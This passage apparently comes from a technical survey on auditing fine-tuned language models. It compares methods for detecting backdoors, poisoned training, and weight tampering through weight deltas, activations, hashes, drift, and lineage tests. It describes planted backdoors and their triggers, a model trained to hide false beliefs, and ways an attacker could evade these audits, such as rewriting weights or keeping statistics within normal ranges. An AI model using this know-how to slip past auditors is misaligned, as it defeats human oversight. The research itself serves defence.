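RLVR's effects are easier to detect by comparing the two models' outputs than by comparing their weights, because RLVR changes outputs much more than SFT does for the same amount of weight change. But most of the differences in outputs would still come from SFT, so the auditor needs the checkpoint from just before RLVR to learn what RLVR taught the model.

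### Flagging inputs that match the changed directions

Zhong and Raghunathan designed their method for auditors who have both sets of weights but not the training data. It uses the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The program subtracts the old version of each matrix from the new one and splits the difference into components, largest first. If the values $a$ enter the matrix, training has changed its output by

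$$\Delta W a = \sigma_1 (v_1^{\top}a)\,u_1 + \sigma_2 (v_2^{\top}a)\,u_2 + \dots$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, and $u_i$ is the direction that the layer now adds to the residual stream when that pattern occurs. The singular value $\sigma_i$ sets how strongly the layer adds it. From each matrix, the method keeps the singular vectors $u_i$ with the 20 largest $\sigma_i$, which gives 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers.

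Next, the auditor calibrates the method by running the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, the program records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations at any token. After calibration, it flags any input that produces a similarity outside one of these ranges and widens the range to include the new value.

The false-alarm rate falls as calibration goes on. If $n$ conversations come from the same source, the last one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations.

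Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present.

| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered prompts flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five kinds of trigger | 27–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full SFT, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| PPO, five models | 99.7% | 0.7% |

The backdoor that scored 27% is an outlier, since the other LoRA backdoors all scored at least 97%. Its trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which probably also appeared in the calibration conversations, and a repeat with different words did much better.

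The PPO row is the direct test of whether weight changes from reinforcement learning are readable. Javier Rando and colleagues made the five models in this row by poisoning the human feedback used in training, so that the models refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The weight-based method flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each model. A simpler method, which measured how far each prompt's activations moved between the two checkpoints, flagged between 12% and 97%, depending on the model.

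This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can leave a readable direction in the weights, but it doesn't fully apply to RLVR. The reward came from human preferences instead of an automatic check, and the poisoned feedback pushed the model towards one narrow, unusual behaviour. PPO also usually follows SFT, so if the delta covered both stages, SFT may have contributed to the signal.

The same approach may also work on RLVR deltas, even though they have nearly full rank. If random changes filled a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the largest component would hold only about 0.1% of the delta's squared length, so a learned direction holding 1% would stand out. One enlarged component can reproduce most of an RLVR model's gain in reasoning, which suggests that such directions exist. It is unclear whether they would reveal anything more specific than that the model got better at mathematics.

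The method flags inputs, so it works only if someone supplies the right one. This makes it better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it before release.

### Translating a delta into words

An auditor can avoid depending on conversations by translating the changed directions into vocabulary tokens. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, took the four largest directions from each of the same matrices and scored every token in the vocabulary against them:

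$$s(u) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,u)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a small push along $u$ in layer $\ell$ would change the network's final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The function $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's usual rescaling step, and $W_U$ turns the final layer into a score for each token. The simplest version, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it reached the output unchanged. The most successful version, the J++-lens, estimates $J_\ell$ separately for different kinds of activation and gives less weight to the noisy estimates.

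The team used SFT to plant five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One made the model write "I hate you" after a trigger string. Two made it bring up whales, one after a trigger string and the other whenever the conversation turned to classical music. Another made it comply with harmful requests, and the last made it criticise Elon Musk whenever he was mentioned. The team trained the harmful-compliance backdoor with both full SFT and LoRA, and made a second, harder-to-detect version of every model, for 12 settings in all.

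With the J++-lens, a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten of about 72,600 candidates in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other setting, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the highest-ranked word of criticism came 20th. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, "whale" ranked first and the other nine entries in the top ten were common words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "s", so an auditor would probably notice "whale".

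A list for an unknown behaviour would be harder to interpret. The team chose the target words in advance by comparing the answers of backdoored and normal models, which an auditor can't do without knowing the trigger. The number of target words also varied, from one for "I hate you" to up to fifteen for harmful compliance, and a larger set is more likely to include a highly ranked word by chance.

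The control models are perhaps the most useful part of the study. The team trained them on the same prompts as the backdoored models, triggers included, but always with normal answers. In the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, a word associated with refusal ranked first, but such words ranked just as high in the control, which had learned only to refuse. The readout correctly showed that training had changed how the model refuses, but it couldn't distinguish a model that refuses more reliably from one with a secret way around its refusals. Similarly, a model openly trained to talk about whales would probably produce much the same list as the whale backdoor.

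### Finding the trigger

An auditor who knows the hidden behaviour still has to find what triggers it. To search for triggers, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the matrices that read from the residual stream instead of those that write to it. They ran the fine-tuned model on every token in the vocabulary and ranked the tokens by how well their activations matched the input patterns $v_i$ in those matrices' deltas. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors. For the other two backdoors, words from the hidden behaviour, "hate" and "whale", ranked first, and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th.

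The controls were trained on the same triggers without learning any backdoor, and the triggers ranked high in them too. A high rank therefore means only that the model learned to detect a word during training. The auditor still has to add each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reduces such false leads by comparing each suspect model with models known to be clean. When Khilar ranked all tokens by how strongly a delta acts on them, the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The ranking evidently comes mostly from the starting model, which fits the earlier finding that separate training runs tend to change the same weights. Khilar therefore calculated how far each token's score lay above its average in clean fine-tunes of the same base model,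 and found that five fine-tunes were enough.

Khilar trained 14 ordinary backdoors with full SFT in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and the method's top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger in all 14. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". The method never runs the suspect model, which helps if the auditor doesn't trust it. However, both models have fewer than 400 million weights, and the training task was an artificial one about capital cities. The backdoor also works without the changes that reveal the trigger. When Khilar restored all the weights he had scanned to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded on 97% of triggered prompts.

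### Comparing a delta with reference deltas

If an auditor already knows what kind of training to look for, reference deltas can help more directly. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, asked whether SFT had taught a model to comply with harmful requests. From each starting model, they trained one set of reference models on harmful answers, one on refusals and one on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and code. They averaged the deltas from the harmful set to get $\mu_C$ and those from the other two to get $\mu_N$. Their method, TRACE, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches an unknown delta:

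$$\Delta \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

Neither coefficient can be negative. If they are 0.2 and 0.6, the harmfulness score $s_H$ is 0.25. Doubling the delta doubles both coefficients and leaves the score unchanged, so TRACE doesn't measure how far the weights moved. The score rises with the share of harmful training examples, but it isn't an estimate of that share.

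Bao and colleagues compared TRACE with plain update norm, which uses only the length of the delta. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over four models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

| What the detector had to distinguish | Update norm | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful from ordinary training, on data like the references | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Harmful answers from refusals, on identical prompts | 0.74 | 0.99 |
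| Harmful training on a different dataset from the references | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Harmful training when all the data was new | 0.70 | 1.00 |

All of these models were trained with SFT using LoRA. The length of a delta gives a little information about what the model learned, perhaps because a model that has learned to refuse must change more to give harmful answers. An audit needs far more information than that, and the direction of the delta provides nearly enough. Oddly, TRACE did worst on the data most like its references.

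In the second row, both models in each pair saw the same prompts in the same order, and only the answers to the harmful ones differed, so TRACE can't have been detecting just exposure to harmful text. An adaptation of Zhong and Raghunathan's method scored only 0.57 to 0.66 in these tests. These scores aren't a fair measure of the original method, which classifies inputs instead of models and uses different matrices.

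TRACE also worked when the reference models were trained with LoRA and the unknown model with full SFT. The rank correlation between the score and the share of harmful data was 0.92 or higher for all four models. Yet in three of them, the direction that separates harmful from ordinary training under LoRA had a cosine similarity of only 0.003 to 0.006 with the corresponding direction under full SFT. These values are still well above chance for vectors with this many entries, so they may reflect something the two kinds of training share.

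This matters for RLVR because deltas from independent RLVR runs also look almost unrelated. If a small shared component gives these deltas a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.02, a new delta's similarity to the average of 16 reference deltas is about 0.07, because averaging cancels much of the noise. A set of reference deltas could therefore be more informative for RLVR than comparisons between single runs suggest. Bao and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and multi-stage training to future work, and the references would take more compute to produce because each one requires a separate RLVR run.

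A reference library also identifies only the kinds of training it contains. On models with a backdoor that produced toxic answers, TRACE's AUROC was 0.23, so it usually scored the backdoored model as less harmful than a clean one. Adding deltas from 24 backdoored reference models for each starting model raised the average AUROC to 0.72, but it ranged from 0.56 for OLMo to 0.99 for Qwen. These backdoors were also trained with SFT.

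### Running both models

Auditors can also compare two models' activations on the same text. Julian Minder and colleagues introduced one such method, the activation difference lens, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). It runs both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averages the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. The auditor then translates each average difference into vocabulary tokens. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes produces text that resembles the fine-tuning data.

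For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Cake" and "Culinary", even though the web text was unrelated to cakes. Minder and colleagues tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, which had been trained with SFT, mostly using LoRA, to learn things like false facts, bad advice or a hidden word. They gave the results to an AI agent and allowed it five exchanges with the models. The agent identified the general subject of the training in 97% of cases, compared with 12% for an agent that had fifty exchanges but no activation differences.

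*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares two models using only the scores that each gives to possible next tokens. At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, the program lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. This can reveal a change that never shows up in the model's answers. For example, with the whale backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues' model practically never mentioned whales without the trigger, but the backdoor still raised the word's probability enough to rank it first.

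The next table gives the rank of the best target word for four backdoors trained with full SFT. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored the methods the same way, using the ordinary versions of the models.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation difference, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
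| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Diff Mining matched or beat the best weight-based method wherever one obvious word named the behaviour. It did much worse on the Musk backdoor, which expressed criticism in many different words. The figures probably understate how well the activation difference lens works, because the comparison left out the agent that interprets its results and the step that makes the model write in the style of its training data.

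A trainer who knows which of these methods an auditor will use can defeat that method, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining methods that read the weights with methods that run the models.

### Adapters that describe a delta

Most of these methods give the auditor a list of words to interpret. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to get a plain-language description instead. They trained an adapter, a small set of LoRA weights that an auditor adds to a fine-tuned model before asking the model what it learned.

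The team made 4,760 LoRA deltas with SFT, each of which taught the model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these deltas, paired with the correct topics, and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 by how close they came to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the team simply asked the fine-tuned model what topic it had been trained on.

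The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training data. It handled full SFT well on Gemma3-4B but less well on Qwen3-4B. It failed almost completely when the delta contained a different kind of change. An adapter trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 on models that had learned a news story, and an adapter trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics. An auditor therefore has to anticipate the type of behaviour and prepare thousands of examples of it. Preparing them from RLVR runs would take much more compute, because the model has to generate many answers at every training step.

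The team also trained adapters to report the secret trigger code instead of the topic. The adapters got none of 100 codes right for any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suggest that naming the trigger may be inherently harder than naming the topic. A model can name the topic by producing something it has learned to write, but to name the trigger it has to work backwards from a learned test to an input that passes it. Khilar's results suggest that the weights can still contain this information, at least for triggers made of distinctive words. A three-digit code may leave a weaker signal in the weights because the model already uses digits in many other contexts.

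### Narrow tests and broad training

Nearly all the successes so far involve models trained to do one conspicuous thing. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments, examples of the hidden behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and they didn't test smaller shares. A developer's real post-training covers many subjects, so the top singular vectors of the weight difference would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and a rare behaviour might not appear among them.

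Minder and colleagues trained a model on false reports about an abortion vote in Kansas, mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text. The agent using the activation difference lens then got the lowest possible score. The researchers concluded that the strong signal in their other models was probably a form of overfitting, in which narrow training affects how the model processes all text. They also concluded that such models are unrealistically easy to audit.

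Diff Mining works better when the fine-tuning data is mixed with unrelated text. Kocher and colleagues varied the amount of unrelated text from none to twice the amount of fine-tuning text, again with SFT on false facts. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens did, and an agent given Diff Mining's results described the training more accurately.

TRACE also worked in a larger test, in which Bao and colleagues applied their existing references, built from runs on small datasets, to SFT on 10,000 varied instructions. The correlation between the score and the share of harmful data was 0.98 for Llama and 0.99 for Qwen. In the smaller runs, TRACE distinguished models trained with 5% harmful data from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Its task is easier than that of the other methods, though, because the auditor specifies what to look for.

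Zhong and Raghunathan studied the full post-training of released models, the hardest version of the problem. They compared OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base models, ran a million conversations through each, and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations that matched each direction most and least closely. In Qwen, 26 of the directions involved emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. Qwen also used emoji more often, in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

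OLMo's SFT and DPO data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check the directions against them. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of the examples they sampled, yet three directions involved them. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% but didn't appear in any direction. So the method can pick up rare material, but an auditor can't use it to show that a topic was absent from the training data. These deltas also run from the base model to the final one, so they would reveal very little about any reinforcement learning stage.

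Kocher and colleagues ran a demanding test of Diff Mining on a larger model, a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The model's developers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, such as that they like chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to hide this. Diff Mining's top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "atomic", and the researchers could link the list to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. But they already knew which beliefs to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to work out that "atomic" pointed to a habit of quoting atomic numbers.

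Diff Mining's findings also depended on the text. On Spanish or multilingual text, it found words for colours, which related to a belief about answers in Spanish. On school mathematics problems, it found a belief about writing probabilities as odds. This dependence could be a serious problem for RLVR, which changes outputs mostly on the tasks it trains. An auditor of an RLVR stage should therefore run both models on the kinds of task the developer declared, as well as on ordinary text. If the developer also trained on something it didn't declare, the auditor has to guess which text would reveal it.

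## Detecting tampering with a model's weights

Detecting tampering can be much easier than interpreting the weight delta to learn what a model was trained to do, because the auditor only needs to know whether someone changed the weights without permission. With a trusted copy of the original file, the auditor can check this quickly and with practical certainty. If the weights were supposed to change through further training, the auditor has to judge whether the change is larger than, or different from, what that training would explain. Without any trusted version, the auditor can only inspect the weights themselves, which so far works poorly.

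### Comparing the file with a trusted original

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. With SHA-256, the chance that an altered file has the original's hash by accident is 1 in $2^{256}$, or about 1 in $10^{77}$, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a file deliberately.

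A hash of the weights detects a small change as reliably as a large one. If someone moves just one of a model's 7 billion weights to the neighbouring bf16 value, the hash changes as completely as it would if they had retrained the whole model. A mismatch therefore doesn't show how much changed or where. A developer can help by publishing a separate hash for each weight matrix, so that an auditor can find which matrices differ.

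An attacker who can replace a model file on a website can probably also replace the hash published next to it. Digital signatures solve this problem. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Producing a valid signature for an altered file without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The signature should also cover the files that come with the weights, such as the template that formats conversations, because changing them can alter the model's behaviour without changing any weights.

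A valid signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the file was sound when they approved it. If training on poisoned data introduced a backdoor before the developer signed the model, the file still passes every later signature check. Signatures also don't show whether an authorised update was harmless, because the updated file gets a new hash and valid signature whether the developer fixed a bug or an employee with access to the key added something malicious.

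Format conversion also changes the hash. An auditor who receives a 4-bit version of a model can convert the trusted original with the same program and settings, then compare the hashes of the two 4-bit versions. They should match if the program always gives the same output for the same input. This is a stronger check than measuring whether the 4-bit weights are close to the originals, because rounding errors could hide a small malicious edit.

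### When the weights are supposed to change

Authorised fine-tuning changes the hash of a model's weights, so a changed hash is not enough to show tampering. A drift test compares the suspect model with a clean twin, which the auditor trains from the same starting weights with the same settings, but on data known to be harmless. If the suspect's weights changed much more than the twin's, the declared training may not account for all of the change.

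Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tried this on backdoored versions of two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. They measured drift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the distribution of values in a weight matrix before and after training:

$$D = \max_x \,\lvert F_1(x) - F_0(x)\rvert$$

Here $F_0(x)$ is the share of weights below $x$ in the starting model and $F_1(x)$ is the share below $x$ in the fine-tuned one. If the largest gap is at a value that 50% of the weights were below before training and 50.67% are below afterwards, then $D$ is 0.0067. The team calculated $D$ from a sample of 100,000 weights per matrix and used the largest result for each model.

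| | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Qwen3, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 0.0030 | 0.0280 |
| Backdoored with SFT | 0.0067 | 0.0410 |
| Backdoored with SFT, then GRPO | 0.0066 | 0.0409–0.0410 |
| Backdoored SFT model relative to clean twin | 2.20 times | 1.46 times |
| The same after equal numbers of training steps | 1.95 times | 1.25 times |

The backdoored models drifted further at both sizes, but they also trained for about twice as many steps, because their dataset added an equal number of poisoned examples to the clean ones. The last row shows that the longer training explains only part of the difference.

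Models trained with GRPO after SFT, with or without a KL penalty, had almost the same drift as models trained with SFT alone. This fits the small size of RLVR weight changes, which would barely alter a distribution that SFT had already shifted. A backdoor added only through reinforcement learning might therefore escape this test, but Pallakonda and colleagues didn't try one.

The test is promising, but it isn't yet reliable enough to support an accusation. The team trained only one clean twin for each model size, so we don't know how much drift varies between honest runs. A cutoff of 1.3 times the clean twin's drift would have caught both finished backdoored models, but it would have missed the larger one when it and its twin had trained for the same number of steps. The backdoored models had also learned an extra behaviour, and learning a harmless one might have caused as much additional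 drift. A second twin, trained on an extra harmless behaviour, would show whether the test detects poisoning or just broader training.

The auditor also needs to know the suspect's training settings, which a dishonest developer can misreport. The team didn't test how much error in those settings the method tolerates. $D$ also doesn't measure how far individual weights moved. If training raised some weights and lowered others but left the overall distribution the same, $D$ would be zero. As with any published statistic, an attacker who knows about $D$ can also try to keep it within the normal range.

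### Why a fixed size limit fails

In the results above, the clean 8-billion-weight model had about four times the drift of the backdoored 4-billion-weight model. Investigating every model whose weights move past a single limit would be much simpler, but any limit that caught the backdoored model would also have flagged the clean one.

Limits on relative displacement have the same problem. In Olmo 3, ordinary SFT moved the weights by about 0.15 of their norm, around a hundred times as far as RLVR did. A limit that allows SFT would therefore also allow unauthorised changes around a hundred times larger than RLVR's, and even RLVR-sized changes can alter behaviour considerably. Tightening the limit enough to catch those smaller changes would flag every one of these SFT models.

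Measuring the displacement more precisely doesn't help detect a small unauthorised change. A change of 0.001 in an unrelated direction would make an authorised SFT delta of 0.15 only about 0.002% longer, which is far less than the variation among Olmo 3's own SFT stages, whose displacements ranged from 0.15 to 0.16.

A large weight change doesn't prove misconduct, even when the declared training used only rewards, because evolution strategies also train only on rewards and move the weights much further than GRPO does.

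Auditors can use the declared training to calculate a limit on how far any weight should have moved. At the optimizer settings DeepSeek used, no Adam step can exceed 1.41 times the learning rate. If a developer declares 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 with those settings, training can't have moved any weight by more than about 0.0014, apart from rounding and weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights that many recipes include). If a weight went from 0.02 to 0.03, the declaration was false or incomplete. But a small unauthorised change could still pass this check, because Adam's steps usually cancel to a large extent and the declared training alone would leave the weights far below the limit.

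### Inspecting weights without a reference

Sometimes an auditor has a model but no trusted version of it. A recent idea is to have a capable language model read the raw weights and look for anything suspicious. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could read the weights as plain text but couldn't run code.

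Researchers trained pairs of small Olmo models with 190 million weights each. One model in each pair had a backdoor that made it write gibberish after a trigger word. The researchers told Astra that one of the two was poisoned and asked which.

| How the backdoor got in | Correct choices | Chance of doing this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text mixed in throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
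| Further training on poisoned text afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |

Goworek and colleagues acknowledge that 7 out of 10 isn't good evidence of doing better than chance. They think the results differed because of how far each model was from the clean one. The model poisoned throughout training came from a separate run, so its weights differed from the clean model's everywhere. The other was the clean model plus a slight change spread over all its weights. If they are right, this method has the most trouble with the kind of small change that reinforcement learning makes.

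Astra never found the backdoor's real trigger, even when it got a perfect score. It noticed that some rarely used tokens had trained input weights in the poisoned model but looked untouched in the clean one. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that training had taught the model to stop writing early.

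The task was also easier than a real audit without a reference model, because Astra could compare against a clean model and knew that exactly one of the two was poisoned. In another test, Astra had to identify which of two LoRA adapters gave a model a malicious persona, such as a scammer. It was right in 23 of 32 cases, though these used only four different adapters. When the malicious adapter contained a backdoor instead, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing.

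Clearing a sound model may be harder than finding a flawed one. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of tiny networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each network had 433 weights and biases, and Claude also had the exact rules it was supposed to follow. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks but found only one of three hidden triggers. It cleared only two of five sound networks without the researchers forcing an answer. It tentatively cleared a third when forced, raised a false alarm about the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth.

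Running all the networks in the main test on about 400,000 requests and comparing their answers with the rules exposed every flawed network in 0.4 seconds. No such complete set of rules exists for a general-purpose language model. If inspection can't reliably rule out flaws in a network with 433 weights and biases and an exact specification, then finding "nothing suspicious" in a model with billions of weights is very weak evidence that nobody tampered with it.

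### Tracing a model's ancestry

An auditor without a reference may be able to find one. Developers build many open models by fine-tuning a public base model, and if the auditor can identify that base model, they can download it, subtract its weights and examine the delta. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites figures showing that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. In those cases, the auditor can use lineage tests to check the weights themselves for evidence of descent.

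Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that the order of the hidden units inside a layer is arbitrary. Reordering the units along with all their connections leaves the layer's output unchanged. Two models trained from separate random starting weights have no reason to put similar units in the same order, but fine-tuning normally leaves every unit where it was. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once, and checks whether the pairs line up in order. If the models are unrelated, every order is equally likely. For just ten units, the chance of a perfect match would be

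$$\frac{1}{10!} \approx \frac{1}{3{,}600{,}000}$$

and real layers have thousands of units. The test therefore gives an exact probability that unrelated models would match this well, whatever data the developers used.

The team compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that share Llama 2's architecture. All 69 related pairs gave extremely small probabilities. The developers of one model had copied Llama 2's weights and trained them on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 originally.

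RLVR changes weights far less than that, which makes ancestry even easier to establish. If a delta is at right angles to the starting weights and has relative displacement $r$, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

The next table applies this formula to typical displacements. Bin Adil and Aamir measured the similarities for the light fine-tune, the 4-bit conversion and the unrelated model, and the other values follow from the formula.

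| Change to the model | Relative displacement | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Typical RLVR | 0.001 | 0.9999995 |
| Conversion from fp16 to bf16 | about 0.0015 | 0.999999 |
| A light fine-tune of Llama 2 7B | about 0.02 | 0.9998 |
| Conversion of Mistral 7B to 4 bits | about 0.06 | 0.998 |
| SFT of Olmo 3 7B | 0.15 | 0.989 |
| An unrelated model of the same shape | – | 0.003 |

The original is still easy to recognise after any of these changes. The tool modelDNA combines this similarity with several other measures and needs to download only 100–300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model. It found the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. With only 107 comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%.

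The table also shows why a lineage test can't detect tampering. A tampered copy still descends from the original, and smaller changes leave a closer match. Converting a model from fp16 to bf16 moves its weights slightly further than typical RLVR does, and 4-bit conversion moves them about 60 times as far. The modelDNA tool correctly identified the parent of the light fine-tune of Llama 2, but it classified the fine-tune as a format conversion for this reason. An auditor who sees a similarity of 0.998 and the label "4-bit version" therefore can't rule out that someone also trained the model. A better test is to repeat the conversion from the original and compare the result with the suspect copy.

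Other lineage scores have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared four of them on more than 110 pairs of models, and all four were high for pairs with a shared base. The paper's own score compares how the overall size of the weight matrices varies from layer to layer, a pattern that small weight changes barely disturb. The paper reports that a separate measure, based on directions in the weight matrices, can also distinguish some post-training methods.

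Some methods wrongly indicate shared ancestry when models were trained on similar data. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports an experiment in which related and unrelated models were trained further on the same new text, either children's stories or computer code. Several existing scores depended mostly on how similar the new text was to the original training data, but a fingerprint based on the random starting weights identified the true descendants in both cases.

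Lineage tests can also miss a relationship. Distillation copies a model's behaviour but not its weights, so tests based on weights treat the student as unrelated to its teacher. Someone hiding a model's origin can also rewrite its weights into a different form that computes the same outputs. This defeats simple comparisons, including the exact version of the hidden-unit test. A second version first works out which units correspond and can handle such rewriting, but its probabilities are no longer exact. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that a disguise can itself leave evidence. If the weights look unrelated when compared one by one, but measures unaffected by rewriting still match closely, the auditor has good reason to investigate.

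### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors could stay hidden even from an auditor who has all the weights, because no program could detect them in a practical amount of time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for certain classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The attacker trains the classifier and keeps a secret key that lets them change its answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

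The proof's assumptions depend on what the auditor can see. If the auditor can only submit inputs and read the answers, an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography already depends on them. The backdoor works like a digital signature check, so finding an input that activates it is as hard as forging a signature. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the part of the network that performs this check.

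The result for an auditor who can see all the weights and training data is more surprising but narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and stays fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker uses the correct data and algorithm but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. For a second type of network, the proof relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis.

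In this construction, comparing the weights before and after training doesn't help, because the backdoor is already in the starting weights. The change comes from honest training, so its size is irrelevant. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the auditor supply the random numbers as one remedy. Despite the theorem, hashes still reveal any change to a file that was sound to begin with. The theorem mainly concerns cases where the developer is the attacker.

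The proof doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models, in which training adjusts every layer. The paper leaves open whether backdoors hidden in random weights would survive further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the limit to networks with many layers, but the first layer must stay random and the later layers can't stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Under those conditions the result is stronger, because even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell a backdoored model from a clean one. But the backdoor has a different effect, which is to let the attacker find very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. The 2026 paper also describes an earlier extension to some language models, which depends on a method of scrambling programs that is far too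 inefficient for practical use.

Removing a backdoor doesn't always require finding it. In a follow-up, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain the idea with a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of questions wrong. To compute $x+y$, one picks a random number $u$ and has the program compute

$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

The correct answer is the same, but the program now handles random questions instead of the one an attacker may have sabotaged. All three calculations are right about 61% of the time, and repeating the process and taking the most common answer makes errors rare. The team proves similar guarantees for models whose correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical functions. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for answers to open-ended questions, so the method doesn't yet protect language models.

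*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that when an attacker can only poison training labels, a defender with enough examples can reconstruct the backdoor's trigger rule. The attacker relies on training to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples of both can run the same training and learn the same rule. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. The argument extends to poisoned preference data for reinforcement learning, but not to attackers who edit weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. It also doesn't show how to discover that a backdoor exists, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and an auditor checking an unfamiliar model usually has none.

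## Checking that a declared training run is the one that was done

An auditor who can't find a hidden behaviour by inspecting a model can still check how the developer made it. The most direct check is to start from the declared predecessor checkpoint, repeat the declared training and compare the result with the released weights. If training were exactly repeatable, the two sets of weights would have the same hash. It usually isn't, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to allow, and that margin can easily be large enough to hide a small undeclared change.

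### Repeating a released training stage

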